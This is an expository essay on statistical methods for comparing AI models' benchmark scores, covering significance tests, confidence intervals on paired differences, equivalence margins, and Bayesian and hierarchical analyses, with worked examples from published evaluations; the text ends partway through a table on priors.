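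A result near the significance threshold may not be conclusive, as a comparison of Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B shows. On the 10,042-question benchmark HellaSwag, Gemma-7B correctly answered 295 questions that Llama-3-8B missed, and Llama-3-8B correctly answered 249 that Gemma-7B missed, a gap of 0.46 percentage points. McNemar's test gives p = 0.049 with the normal approximation and p = 0.054 when the probability is calculated exactly. N*, the number of questions needed for a good chance of detecting a difference of this size, is 20,255, about twice the size of the benchmark (q ≈ 0.5).

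An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. The models in eighth and ninth place on MMLU-Pro were 0.86 points apart with a p-value of 0.007, but resolving that gap would take 13,086 questions (N*), slightly more than the benchmark contains. Four of the nine gaps are unresolved by this measure, while three would fail the usual 0.05 standard.

Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair q contains no information beyond the p-value, so q has the p-value's main defect. The small benchmark's 3-point gap and the large benchmark's 0.3-point gap both have a q of 0.55. The check is also stricter than the 80% target suggests. If the true difference is exactly what a benchmark has 80% power to detect, z will vary around 2.80, and the check will classify the gap as unresolved about half the time. Kotawala's counts are good evidence that many displayed rankings lack firm support, but they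 don't show that the models in those pairs are equally good.

Kotawala also wrongly describes Miller's sample-size formula as one for unpaired comparisons. Kotawala reports that the paired calculation needs fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15. But Miller states that the formula assumes a paired analysis, and its ω² term subtracts the covariance between the two models' scores. With one attempt per question, the two formulas are the same. The factor of 2.15 is a fair measure of how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed, but it doesn't show an improvement on Miller's formula.

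### A rule that binds people with an interest in the result

The developer of a new model usually wants it to win, and can present a small lead as an advance in many ways. Choosing a significance level beforehand limits this freedom. If the developer commits to 1,000 questions and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, a model that is no better than its rival has at most a 2.5% chance of being declared significantly better.

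The limit holds only if the developer keeps to the plan. Suppose the two models are equal and the developer checks the p-value after each of five equal batches of questions, stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05. The chance of a significant result then rises from 5% to about 14%. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo sees this sensitivity as an argument for the test. In the comments on Christian Hennig's blog post *Statistical tests in five random research papers of 2024*, Mayo agreed with a reader that the real reason to focus on p-values is to keep scientists from getting away with stopping when it suits them or inventing hypotheses after seeing the results. Mayo pointed out that such practices do not affect likelihood ratios, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data.

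Evaluators who need to check repeatedly can use a test designed for it. Kotawala reanalysed the MMLU-Pro rankings with such a test, whose error limit holds however often the evaluator checks. It required about 2.15 times as many questions (this matches the figure for pairing only by coincidence) and left five of the nine gaps unresolved.

Hennig, a statistician at the University of Bologna, defends the test on simpler grounds. Four of the five papers in the post used significance tests, and Hennig found plenty of errors in them but none that led to a grossly misleading conclusion. One paper compared horses in a pasture and in a paddock. The levels of one substance were nearly the same in both (p = 0.77), while those of another clearly differed (p = 0.007). Hennig considers this a proper use of the test, because researchers can't treat a difference as a sign of anything meaningful if they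 can't distinguish it from meaningless random variation.

Hennig agrees with the critics that people constantly misinterpret tests, but doubts that another method would help. Hennig's reason is that researchers can apply a cut-off to a posterior probability just as easily, as Benavoli and colleagues do. Hennig also opposes making significance a condition of publication, because that encourages researchers to fish for significant results. A fixed threshold can restrain a developer with a stake in the result, but the developer can also fish for results that meet it.

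### A null hypothesis about the whole distribution of answers

In *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, Google researchers Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023) propose testing a different null hypothesis, that on each item both systems' responses come from the same distribution. They study cases where human raters supply the reference answers and often disagree, and where each system may also give several responses to the same item. In the abstract on Google's research site, they accuse earlier work of a "common fallacy of equality of probabilities".

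To find out what difference chance alone would produce, they pool the two systems' responses to each item and draw two imaginary systems from the pool. They score both against the human answers, record the difference, and repeat this many times. Then they compare these differences with the difference between the real systems.

Wein and colleagues tested several versions of this procedure on simulated data with 1,000 items and five responses per item, where they could calculate the correct p-value. When the two systems were very similar, a version that kept only the first response to each item gave p-values that were off by at least 0.06 on every scoring measure tested. An error that large can turn a clearly non-significant result into a significant one. When all five responses were kept, the smallest error was below 0.002.

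The same-distribution null has a clear practical meaning, since it is true if B is A under another name. But it is stricter than the exact null. The models described earlier, whose strengths in algebra and geometry cancel out exactly, satisfy the exact null because their true scores are equal, even though their answers to individual questions come from different distributions. Critics who find the exact null implausible for two different models should find the same-distribution null even less plausible.

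Testing whether two models have the same response distribution can mislead an evaluator about which model is better. Suppose the sample happens to contain too many algebra questions. The model that is stronger in algebra will score higher on it, and with enough responses per question, the test can reject the null hypothesis even though the models' true scores are equal. That rejection matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether the models behave identically. For ranking models by average score, the null of exactly zero difference in true scores is closer to the question, and calling it a fallacy seems harsh.

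### The critics' reply

Critics can accept most of this defence and still see no need for the test. The small benchmark's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero, so a reader can conclude that A is better, with the same 2.5% limit on wrong-sign errors. McDaid and colleagues describe how to read each of their conclusions from a 95% and a 90% interval. An interval that includes zero shows that apparent progress could be noise, and it also shows how large the difference might be. A developer can commit to an interval in advance as well as to a p-value, and can spoil either one by stopping the evaluation when the result looks good.

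The critics' other complaint is that "significant" sounds like "large" or "important", even when it describes the 0.3-point lead on the large benchmark. *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing* (Nickerson, 2000), a long review of the controversy, names misunderstanding by users as one of the critics' main concerns. The directional reading would help a little, since "direction settled" suggests nothing about size. Readers would still need the interval or a test against a margin to judge whether a lead is large enough to matter.

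Defenders can answer that people misread confidence intervals too. Greenland and colleagues list attaching a probability to one particular interval as a mistake, and Mayo, in *Do P-Values Exaggerate the Evidence?* (2020), describes it as widespread. This weakens the claim that intervals would end the confusion, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. Hennig's defence of the p-values in the horse study assumes that the researchers also report the size of the differences.

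## The case for reporting confidence intervals on the score difference

Many critics of the test would replace it with estimation, in which an evaluator reports the observed difference between two models and a confidence interval to show how precisely the data determine it. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman wrote that researchers who report intervals mostly have no need for significance tests and "are much better off without them". Hopkins (2022), in *Replacing statistical significance and non-significance with better approaches to sampling uncertainty*, quotes the passage and agrees. Hopkins argues that testing whether an effect could be zero misses the point if the question is whether it is large enough to matter.

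The width of a confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is, which a significance test does not. Greenland and colleagues compare an interval from 5 to 40 with one from −5 to 10. Only the first excludes zero, but the second is more precise because it is less than half as wide. They also describe two trials that both find a difference of 3 but have p-values of 0.13 and 0.003, because their standard errors are 2 and 1. By contrast, the small and large benchmarks have the same p-value of 0.038, but A's lead could be nearly 6 points on the small one and is probably below 0.6 on the large one.

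### Reading an interval against a margin

To judge whether a difference matters, a reader needs a *margin*, the smallest difference that would matter for their purpose. For the company that would switch from B to A for a gain of at least 1 point, the margin is 1 point. The company treats the two models as practically equal if the difference is between −1 and +1. This range is the *equivalence band*, also called the region of practical equivalence (ROPE).

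An interval can be positioned relative to this band in four ways. The table adds two benchmarks to the small and large ones, and A and B disagree at the same rate on all of them.

| Questions | Observed difference (points) | 95% interval (points) | p-value | Position of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 3.9 | below 0.001 | Wholly above the margin |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.58 | 0.038 | Wholly inside the equivalence band |
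| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.8 | 0.038 | Across the band's upper edge |
| 200 | 3.0 | −3.3 to 9.3 | 0.35 | Across both edges |

With 10,000 questions, the company can conclude that A is better by enough to justify switching. With 100,000 questions and a 0.3-point lead, it can conclude that the models are practically equal, even though the difference is statistically significant. With 1,000 questions, A's lead may or may not reach 1 point, but a 1-point lead for B is implausible. That would be enough for a company that wants to switch because A is cheaper and only needs to know that A isn't much worse. With 200 questions, either model could be ahead by far more than the margin, so the company has learned almost nothing about which to choose.

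Hopkins counts six positions because an interval can also favour B, either by lying wholly below the band or by crossing its lower edge. Hopkins adds that significance is neither sufficient nor necessary for concluding that a difference is large enough to matter. The large benchmark shows that it isn't sufficient. The claim that it isn't necessary depends on Hopkins's use of 90% intervals, which are narrower, because a 95% interval wholly above 1 point also excludes zero.

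Showing that a model's lead exceeds the margin takes more data than showing that it exceeds zero. If A's true lead is 3 points, an evaluator needs about 1,800 questions for an 80% chance that the confidence interval will exclude zero, and about 4,100 for an 80% chance that it will lie wholly above a margin of 1 point.

### Why the interval must be on the difference

Charts of benchmark results often give each model its own error bar, and readers check whether the bars overlap. In the small benchmark, A scored 70.0%, with a 95% interval from 67.2% to 72.8%, and B scored 67.0%, with a 95% interval from 64.1% to 69.9%. These intervals overlap by 2.7 points, but the paired interval on the difference, 0.2 to 5.8 points, excludes zero.

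Requiring that error bars not overlap is too strict, partly because two independent errors rarely both reach their extremes in opposite directions. If two models have equally long bars and independent errors, the bar for their difference is √2 times as long as each, not twice as long. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which most scientists missed this and took overlapping bars to mean that two methods were equivalent. Pairing the models' scores shortens the bar for the difference further.

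For two models that score near 70% on 1,000 questions, these are roughly the smallest gaps that would count as a difference under each method.

| Method | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|
| Separate 95% bars do not overlap | 5.8 |
| Unpaired 95% interval on the difference excludes zero | 4.1 |
| Paired interval excludes zero, correlation 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Paired interval excludes zero, correlation 0.5 | 2.9 |
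| Paired interval excludes zero, correlation 0.7 | 2.2 |

No rule for reading two models' separate bars can work in general, because the bars don't show how often the models fail on the same questions. Even the better rules that statisticians have proposed assume independent samples. *Contrasting Diversity Values* reports that checking 84% intervals for overlap, instead of 95% ones, closely approximates a test at the 0.05 level. Greenland and colleagues note that if one model's 95% bar contains the other's score, the difference is not significant. Suppose A scores 70.0% and B 67.5% on the same 1,000 questions, with only A right on 60 and only B right on 35. A's bar contains B's score, but the paired interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 4.4 points and the p-value is 0.01.

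If two models' 95% error bars don't overlap, the difference between their scores is significant even when the models are paired, because the standard error of the difference can't exceed the sum of the two models' standard errors.

### Why bars of one standard error mislead

AI companies usually draw error bars that extend one standard error either side of the score, according to the computer scientist Ian Arawjo in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Such a bar is only a 68% confidence interval when the sample is large, and *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* notes that it is a 58% interval with three measurements. Arawjo worries that readers who see a gap between two bars feel almost certain that the models differ.

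In the small benchmark, the one-standard-error bars run from 68.6% to 71.4% for A and from 65.5% to 68.5% for B. They don't quite overlap, so A looks like the clear winner. Doubling the bars to 95% intervals makes the models look hard to tell apart. Both charts show the same data, and the paired p-value of 0.038 fits neither impression.

The same gap between two models' one-standard-error bars can represent quite different amounts of evidence that their scores differ. If the models answered different questions, bars that just touch imply a p-value of about 0.16. If they answered the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the p-value is about 0.05. Arawjo recommends 95% bars instead, but acknowledges that they make readers too cautious, since 95% bars that just touch imply a p-value of about 0.006 when the models answered different questions. With a correlation of 0.5,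 it would be about 0.0001. Longer bars therefore make readers too cautious instead of overconfident, and only an interval on the difference avoids both errors.

Unlabelled bars are worse still, because the standard deviation and the standard error can differ greatly. For A's score, the first is 46 points and the second 1.45. Under a checklist for conference authors, reproduced in *Beyond Pairs* (2026), authors should make clear which of the two a bar shows. They may use bars of one standard error if they say so, though bars of two are preferred. Arawjo found that Scale AI labels the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range", and praises METR, an AI evaluation group, for plotting clearly labelled 95% intervals.

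### What evaluators can report

Miller suggests that evaluators add a table of paired differences to their main results. Filled in with Miller's invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, it looks like this:

| Benchmark | Galleon minus Dreadnought (standard error) | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 (0.7) | 1.2 to 3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 (2.1) | −7.2 to 1.0 | 0.64 |
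| MGSM | −2.7 (1.7) | −6.1 to 0.7 | 0.37 |

MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and its standard error allows for the fact that each problem appears once per language. The correlation column lets a reader check the paired standard error against the two models' own:

SE = sqrt(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The HumanEval row fails this check. Miller gives the two models standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0 points. With a correlation of 0.64, the standard error of the difference should be 2.6 points, not 2.1, and the interval should run from −8.3 to 2.1. Both the reported and corrected intervals include zero, but readers could not have found the error without the correlation.

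Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, similarly "report intervals, not p-values" for their paired comparisons. They tested how well language models can predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Their skill score is 0 for a forecaster that repeats the last observed value and 1 for a perfect one. On runs from the first stage of training, the model GPT-5.6 Sol and the curve-fitting program LC-PFN had equal skill scores, with an interval on the difference from −0.066 to 0.064. On later fine-tuning runs, Claude Opus 5 led LC-PFN by 0.008, with an interval from −0.099 to 0.106. Neither difference would be significant in a test against zero, but the first interval is narrower, so it limits the possible gap more tightly.

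Claude Opus 5 also trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.09 on the fine-tuning runs, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.00. By reporting the interval, Zhao and colleagues avoided having to call this borderline result significant or not significant. However, they did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons, and elsewhere they do report one p-value, 0.031, for forecasters that beat a simple rule in all six repetitions of an experiment.

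The *evalci* library, released in July 2026, reports both a confidence interval and a p-value with a single command, given two models' scores on each question. The paper's sample output shows a difference of 0.034 on 1,319 questions, with a 95% interval of 0.005 to 0.063 and a p-value of 0.025. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which flips the sign of each question's difference at random many times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

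The paper's own case study is less informative than this output. It ranks nine models by their published scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark of 14,042 questions, and judges each gap by a p-value adjusted for the 36 possible comparisons. Its chart shows a separate interval for each model. The answers to individual questions weren't public, so a paired analysis was impossible, but the published scores are enough for unpaired intervals on the differences, here without any adjustment:

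| Models | Difference (points) | Adjusted p-value | 95% interval on the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | 0.0036 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 | 0.2 to 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 | 0.1 to 1.5 |

Of the three gaps in the case study, only the first counts as significant. But someone with a 1-point margin would draw the same conclusion about all three, that the gap may or may not be large enough to matter.

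### Is an interval a test in disguise?

Checking only whether an interval contains zero repeats the significance test. *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance*, a survey of a veterinary journal, found such readings in 61% of the discussion sections that gave intervals. In AI research, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examines whether averaging different signals of a model's confidence makes them more useful. It reports that the intervals for the change "all cross zero" and concludes that the data do not support a universal benefit. That conclusion is correct, but one interval for the model DeepSeek runs from −0.029 to 0.086 on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the data are compatible with a sizeable improvement as well as a small loss.

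Greenland and colleagues warn that 95% intervals can be as bad as a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", because they impose the same 0.05 threshold. In the small benchmark, a true difference of 0.1 points lies outside the interval and one of 0.3 points lies inside, although their p-values are similar (0.045 and 0.06). A difference of 3 points is also inside, but its p-value is 1. Reporting several intervals shows this gradation. Here the 50% interval is 2.0 to 4.0 points and the 99% interval is −0.7 to 6.7. Arawjo suggests a "smudge plot", a bar that is solid across the 95% interval and fades out towards the ends of the 99.9% interval.

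Comparing an interval with a margin is also a form of testing. Medical researchers have long used it to check that a new treatment is not unacceptably worse than the standard one. *Null regions* generalises their rule: a test is significant if the whole interval lies outside the range of values that the null hypothesis covers. The objection that reporting an interval is just another way of testing is therefore mathematically correct. But a published interval lets readers choose their own test, so a company with a margin of 1 point and another with a margin of 0.1 can both use it.

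Reporting the observed difference with an exact p-value gives readers nearly the same information as an interval. From a difference of 3.0 and a p-value of 0.038, a reader can work out that z is about 2.07 and the standard error is 3.0/2.07 = 1.45, and then calculate the interval. This doesn't work with "p < 0.001" or with an adjusted p-value like those in the *evalci* case study. The main advantage of an interval over a well-reported test is that readers don't have to do this arithmetic.

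### Confidence is not probability

Since confidence intervals were introduced, people have mistakenly thought that a given 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true difference. *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* reports that when the statistician Jerzy Neyman presented the idea of confidence in 1934, Arthur Bowley replied that it might be a "confidence trick". The paper proposes the name "compatibility interval" because the word "confidence" encourages the mistake.

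Arawjo calls the difference between confidence and probability a "pedantic distinction" that rarely matters in practice, because confidence intervals and Bayesian intervals usually agree on large datasets. The distinction matters when the evaluator has relevant prior knowledge. Suppose A is B with a small adjustment, and similar adjustments in the past typically moved the true score by about half a point, up or down. If those changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the probability that the true difference lies between 0.2 and 5.8 points is about 60%. Calculating this probability requires a prior, which a confidence interval does not use.

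### Leaving the decision to the reader

When the interval crosses the edge of the equivalence band, as it does in the small benchmark, the company can't decide what to do from the interval alone. The company could collect more data, or weigh the cost of switching against the possible gain. An automatic system that chooses between model versions needs a rule fixed in advance.

For medical and other practical settings, Hopkins suggests adopting a change if the 50% interval reaches beneficial values and the 99% interval contains no harmful ones. If a 1-point gain counts as beneficial and a 1-point loss as harmful, the company would switch to A based on the small benchmark but not the 200-question one. Critics say the wider method behind this rule produces too many false positives, which Hopkins disputes. The two levels reflect a judgement that avoiding harm matters more than gaining a benefit,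 and a company choosing between models may weigh them differently.

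## The case for stating probabilities of hypotheses

The company that would switch from B to A for a gain of 1 point wants to know how likely such a gain is. Neither a p-value nor a confidence interval gives that probability. Bayesian methods give a *posterior probability*, the probability of a hypothesis given the data and a stated prior. Supporters want evaluators to report such probabilities because they answer the question readers are asking. *LearnLM* (2024), a report on adapting Google's Gemini models for teaching, cites "directly quantifying the probability of hypotheses" as a reason for using Bayesian analysis. However, the evaluator has to state a prior, and different priors give different answers.

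### From prior to posterior

The evaluator begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution stating what was believed about the true difference δ before the data. The data enter through the *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed result would be for each possible value of δ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of δ is given the data.

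In the small benchmark, the observed lead of 3.0 points is about 8.6 times as likely if δ is 3 points as if δ is 0. If the evaluator's prior for δ is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of 3 points starts out about a third (0.325) as plausible as no difference. After the data, it is 8.6 × 0.325 = 2.8 times as plausible.

Repeating this for every value of δ produces another normal distribution. If the prior has standard deviation τ and the evaluator observes a difference *d*, the posterior has

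mean = d × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

variance = τ² × SE² / (τ² + SE²)

With *d* = 3.0, SE = 1.45 and τ = 2, the posterior mean for A's lead is 1.97 points, with a standard deviation of 1.17. The mean is below the observed 3.0 because large differences are less likely than small ones under the prior. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Under a *flat prior*, every difference is equally plausible, so the prior does not shrink the estimate. The posterior is centred on 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.45, and its middle 95% runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, the same as the confidence interval. An evaluator who accepts the flat prior can say that δ has a 95% chance of being in that range.

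### Three regions

With a margin of 1 point, the evaluator divides the posterior at −1 and +1 and measures the share in each region. Under the flat prior, the upper edge of the equivalence band lies (3.0 − 1)/1.45 = 1.38 standard deviations below the centre, and 91.7% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The small benchmark gives these probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Flat prior | Normal prior, standard deviation 2 points |
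|---|---|---|
| A better by more than 1 point | 0.917 | 0.796 |
| Practically equal | 0.080 | 0.198 |
| B better by more than 1 point | 0.003 | 0.006 |

The same calculation with a flat prior works for the other benchmarks in the previous section:

| Questions | Observed difference (points) | A better by more than 1 point | Practically equal | B better by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
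| 10,000 | 3.0 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.917 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 0.732 | 0.160 | 0.108 |

The interval from 200 questions crossed both edges of the band, so it left open that either model could be better by more than the margin. The probabilities add how likely each case is. A is probably better by more than the margin, and there is about a one in nine chance that B is.

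The company could not decide from the small benchmark with either prior under the 0.95 rule that Benavoli and colleagues suggest. But that rule assumes that a wrong decision is 20 times as bad as making no decision. Choosing A makes sense if a wrong decision is less than 1/(1 − 0.917) ≈ 12 times as bad under the flat prior, or less than about 5 times as bad under the normal prior.

The company could also decide without the threshold. If each point of accuracy is worth the same to it, and switching costs as much as 1 point is worth, it only needs to compare the posterior mean with 1 point. That mean is 3.0 points under the flat prior and 2.0 under the normal prior, so switching has the better expected result under both.

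### One-sided p-values and flat priors

With the flat prior, the probability that B is better than A by any amount is 0.019. The one-sided p-value, the probability that A would lead by at least 3.0 points if the true difference were zero, is also 0.019, half the two-sided p-value of 0.038. These probabilities are equal because each is the probability of a chance error of at least 3.0 points in A's favour. The p-value calculation assumes a true difference of zero and lets the observed difference vary, whereas the Bayesian calculation lets the true difference vary, given the observed 3.0 points.

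Casella and Berger (1987), in *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, showed that this match is part of a wider pattern. They took the hypothesis that an effect is zero or less and found the lowest posterior probability it could have under any prior in a given class. For many classes of prior, that lowest probability equals the one-sided p-value, and for others it is lower.

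If the prior is flat, half the two-sided p-value is the probability that the lower-scoring model is actually better. This partly answers Benavoli and colleagues' objection that a p-value is not the probability of any hypothesis. Under the same prior, Kaiser's procedure, which picks A when z exceeds 1.96, picks A exactly when the probability that B is better is below 2.5%.

Critics can point out that many reasonable priors, including every normal prior centred on zero, give B more than a 0.019 probability of being better. That probability is 0.046 if the normal prior's standard deviation is 2 points, and 0.25 if it is half a point. Anyone who reads the p-value as a probability therefore implicitly assumes a prior that treats a 40-point lead as just as likely as a 1-point lead. The p-value also matches only the probability of which model is better, not of how large the lead is. To get the company's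 0.917 from a p-value, an evaluator would have to test whether A's lead is at most 1 point (p = 0.083), rather than whether it is zero.

James Berger (not the Berger who wrote with Casella) agrees that for one-sided hypotheses, Ronald Fisher's p-values would often be close to the probabilities that the Bayesian Harold Jeffreys would calculate. The numbers diverge when the prior gives some probability to a difference of exactly zero. *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) studies this case.

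The match complicates one claimed advantage of Bayesian analysis. Benavoli and colleagues say that its results, unlike p-values, do not depend on when the researcher intended to stop collecting data. But with a flat prior, stopping once either model has a 97.5% probability of being better is the same rule as stopping at p < 0.05. In the earlier case of two equal models checked after each of five batches, an evaluator using either method will name a winner about 14% of the time. The Bayesian evaluator can reply that the flat prior ruled out exact equality, but a developer's customers would be misled just as often.

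### How the conclusions change in real comparisons

Benavoli and colleagues applied the three regions to their classifiers with a Bayesian version of the t-test. Their model treats each measured difference in accuracy as the true average difference plus normally distributed noise. Like their ordinary test, it accounts for the reuse of data in cross-validation. They chose a "matching" prior, which makes the posterior the same curve that the ordinary test uses.

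On a data set about squash, AODE led naive Bayes by 5.6 points on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). If differences of less than 1 point count as practically equal, the probability was 0.788 that AODE was practically better, 0.086 that the two were practically equal and 0.126 that naive Bayes was practically better. A researcher who had to choose between them would have reason to choose AODE, with about a one in eight chance that it was the practically worse classifier.

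Across ten pairs of classifiers and 54 data sets, their 0.95 rule compared with the significance test as follows:

| Significance test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equal | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

About 29% of the significant differences were therefore not clearly large enough to matter. The hepatitis data set mentioned earlier is one of the six where the difference was significant but the posterior lay inside the band. The Bayesian analysis also gave a conclusion in 222 cases, compared with 199 for the test, because it allows the conclusion that two classifiers are practically equal.

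However, more than half of the 74 new findings of equality came from one pair, a decision-tree program called J48 and a variant of it. Among the other nine pairs, the analysis found practical equality in 34 of 291 non-significant comparisons, or 12%. Because the matching prior leaves the curve unchanged, the different conclusions come from the margin. An evaluator could have reached most of them by comparing a confidence interval with the equivalence band. The Bayesian analysis adds probabilities for cases like the squash data, where the confidence interval is inconclusive.

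Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *Not All Claims are Created Equal*, compared two question-answering systems on the 2,376 school science questions of ARC-easy. A system based on the language model BERT answered 72.4% correctly, and one called Reading Strategies answered 68.9%. The one-sided p-value was 0.0037, and the 90% interval for BERT's lead ran from 1.36 to 5.7 points. (They label it a 95% interval, but it extends only 1.645 standard errors each way. The 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 6.1.) Assuming beforehand that every level of accuracy was equally likely for each system, they calculated a probability of 0.996 that BERT was better. This is 1 minus the one-sided p-value, as expected.

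They nevertheless declined to claim, with 95% probability, that BERT was better by at least 1 point, because the 95% posterior interval, from 0.94 to 6.12 points, began just inside the equivalence band. That rule is stricter than necessary, since the interval leaves out about 2.5% of the posterior at each end, while the claim would hold with up to 5% of the posterior below 1 point. Their figures imply a probability of about 0.97 that BERT's lead exceeds 1 point, which would support the claim. Williams avoids this problem by measuring the share of the whole posterior in each region.

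Williams's example compares a graph neural network with a large language model on sentences that mix Danish and English. In each of 1,000 pairs, the models had to pick the naturally occurring sentence over a copy with the language switch moved. The graph network alone was right on 198 pairs and the language model alone on 159, so the graph network led by 3.9 percentage points. McNemar's test gave p = 0.045, but the probability that the graph network had a practical advantage was only 0.571, and the probability that the two models were practically equal was 0.429.

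Much of that doubt comes from the width of the band. Williams counts the models as practically equal if each wins between about 45% and 55% of their disagreements. With 357 disagreements in 1,000 pairs, that is a margin of about 3.6 points of accuracy. With a margin of 1 point, the probability of a practical advantage would be about 0.94. Readers therefore need to know the margin in points to interpret such a probability.

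Two models can also be practically equal on average and still behave differently. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a comparison on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation prompts, in which model A won on 41 prompts, about half, in a single run. Repeated runs showed that A had a probability above 0.75 of winning on 23 prompts and B had the same on about 20 others, while neither won consistently on the rest. A company could gain by using each model for the prompts it handles better, but a probability about the average difference would not reveal this.

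### Learning the prior from other tasks

If the same two models have taken several benchmarks, an evaluator can use the results on all of them to inform the estimate for each. A *hierarchical model* assumes that the true differences on the individual benchmarks come from a common distribution, for example a normal one with mean μ and standard deviation τ. It estimates μ and τ along with the differences themselves. For given values of μ and τ, the estimate for benchmark *j* is

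μ + (d_j − μ) × τ² / (τ² + SE_j²)

Suppose A leads B by an average of 1 point across many similar benchmarks, and the true lead varies between them with a standard deviation of 2 points. The estimate of A's lead on the small benchmark is then 2.3 points instead of 3.0. If A had the same observed lead on only 200 questions, the estimate would be about 1.6 points, because estimates from noisier results move further towards the average. This method is called partial pooling because it is a compromise between analysing each benchmark separately and treating all the questions as one large benchmark.

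A hierarchical model can also predict how two systems will compare on a new data set. Szymański and Gorman (2020), in *Is the Best Better?*, used one to compare part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Gorman and Steven Bedrick had earlier found that the Stanford tagger was significantly more accurate than LAPOS on the standard division of a news collection into training and test data, but when they divided the collection at random 20 times, Stanford came out ahead only once. Szymański and Gorman trained and tested the taggers on many random divisions of two news collections, and the hierarchical model gave a probability of 0.822 that Stanford and LAPOS were practically equal.

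The earlier significant result depended on one division of the data, so the new analysis provides better evidence about the taggers in general. But its figure of 0.822 needs careful interpretation. Szymański and Gorman drew 50,000 plausible sets of values for the model's parameters and worked out which outcome was most probable on a new data set under each one. Practical equality was the most probable outcome in 82.2% of the sets. If every set gave equality a 40% chance and each tagger a 30% chance of being better, this method would report a probability of 1 for equality. Averaging the probabilities, as Williams does, would give 0.40.

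The prediction is also based on only two collections, both of American financial news. Szymański and Gorman set the band, about 0.2 points on either side, to match the earlier study's confidence intervals, so "practically equal" partly means "hard to tell apart with this much data". They recommend, though, basing the band on how much human annotators disagree or how much error the tagger's users can tolerate.

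Williams applied a hierarchical model to 11 language pairs, including Danish–English. Turkish–English was the only individual pair with a clear winner, the language model, with a probability of 0.996. For a new language pair, the hierarchical model gave a probability of 0.737 that the two systems would be practically equal, 0.210 that the language model would be practically better and 0.053 that the graph network would be practically better.

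The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has developed a framework and software for analysing AI evaluations with statistical models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) explains that evaluation data usually have several levels: repeated attempts at a question, questions within a benchmark, and benchmarks within a field such as coding. The statistical models estimate all the levels together.

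In one example, UK AISI's *HiBayES* compares GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark, the 95% posterior interval was 47% to 53% for GPT-4o's score and 34% to 40% for Claude's. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the intervals were 80% to 83% and 75% to 78%. Ordinary t-tests also found GPT-4o significantly better on both benchmarks, and *HiBayES* acknowledges that the two approaches suggested similar differences. With 1,000 questions from DS-1000 and 3,270 from BoolQ, pooling could do little to improve the estimates.

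Pooling helps more when each task is expensive. Luettgau and colleagues also analysed about ten attempts at each of the 165 tasks of varying difficulty in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. Most tasks were either always or never solved, so they used a model that gives each task its own chance of success. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper that uses the same software, compares hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning with estimates from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. It reports that the hierarchical estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

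Luettgau and colleagues' method for comparing models is less convincing. They conclude that two models differ if their intervals do not overlap, and perform equally if one interval lies entirely within the other. The first rule has the same fault as reading separate error bars. The second can lead to a conclusion of equality when there is too little data to support it. Suppose A scores 70% on 10,000 questions and B scores 66% on 50. B's interval, roughly 53% to 79%, contains all of A's, although B could be more than 10 points worse. The three regions avoid this error because they apply to the difference between the models.

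*Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to score repeated attempts, likewise declares a difference only when the models' intervals do not overlap. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a better method to check whether ending an evaluation early changes the results. It pairs the scores from the full and shortened runs by question, analyses the differences with the institute's framework, and then pools them in a hierarchical model.

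### Are priors arbitrary?

Opponents of Bayesian methods object that an evaluator can change the result by changing the prior. For the small benchmark, this is plainly true:

| Prior for the true difference | Prior probability that the models are within 1 point | Probability that A is better | Probability that A is better by more than 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | near 0 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
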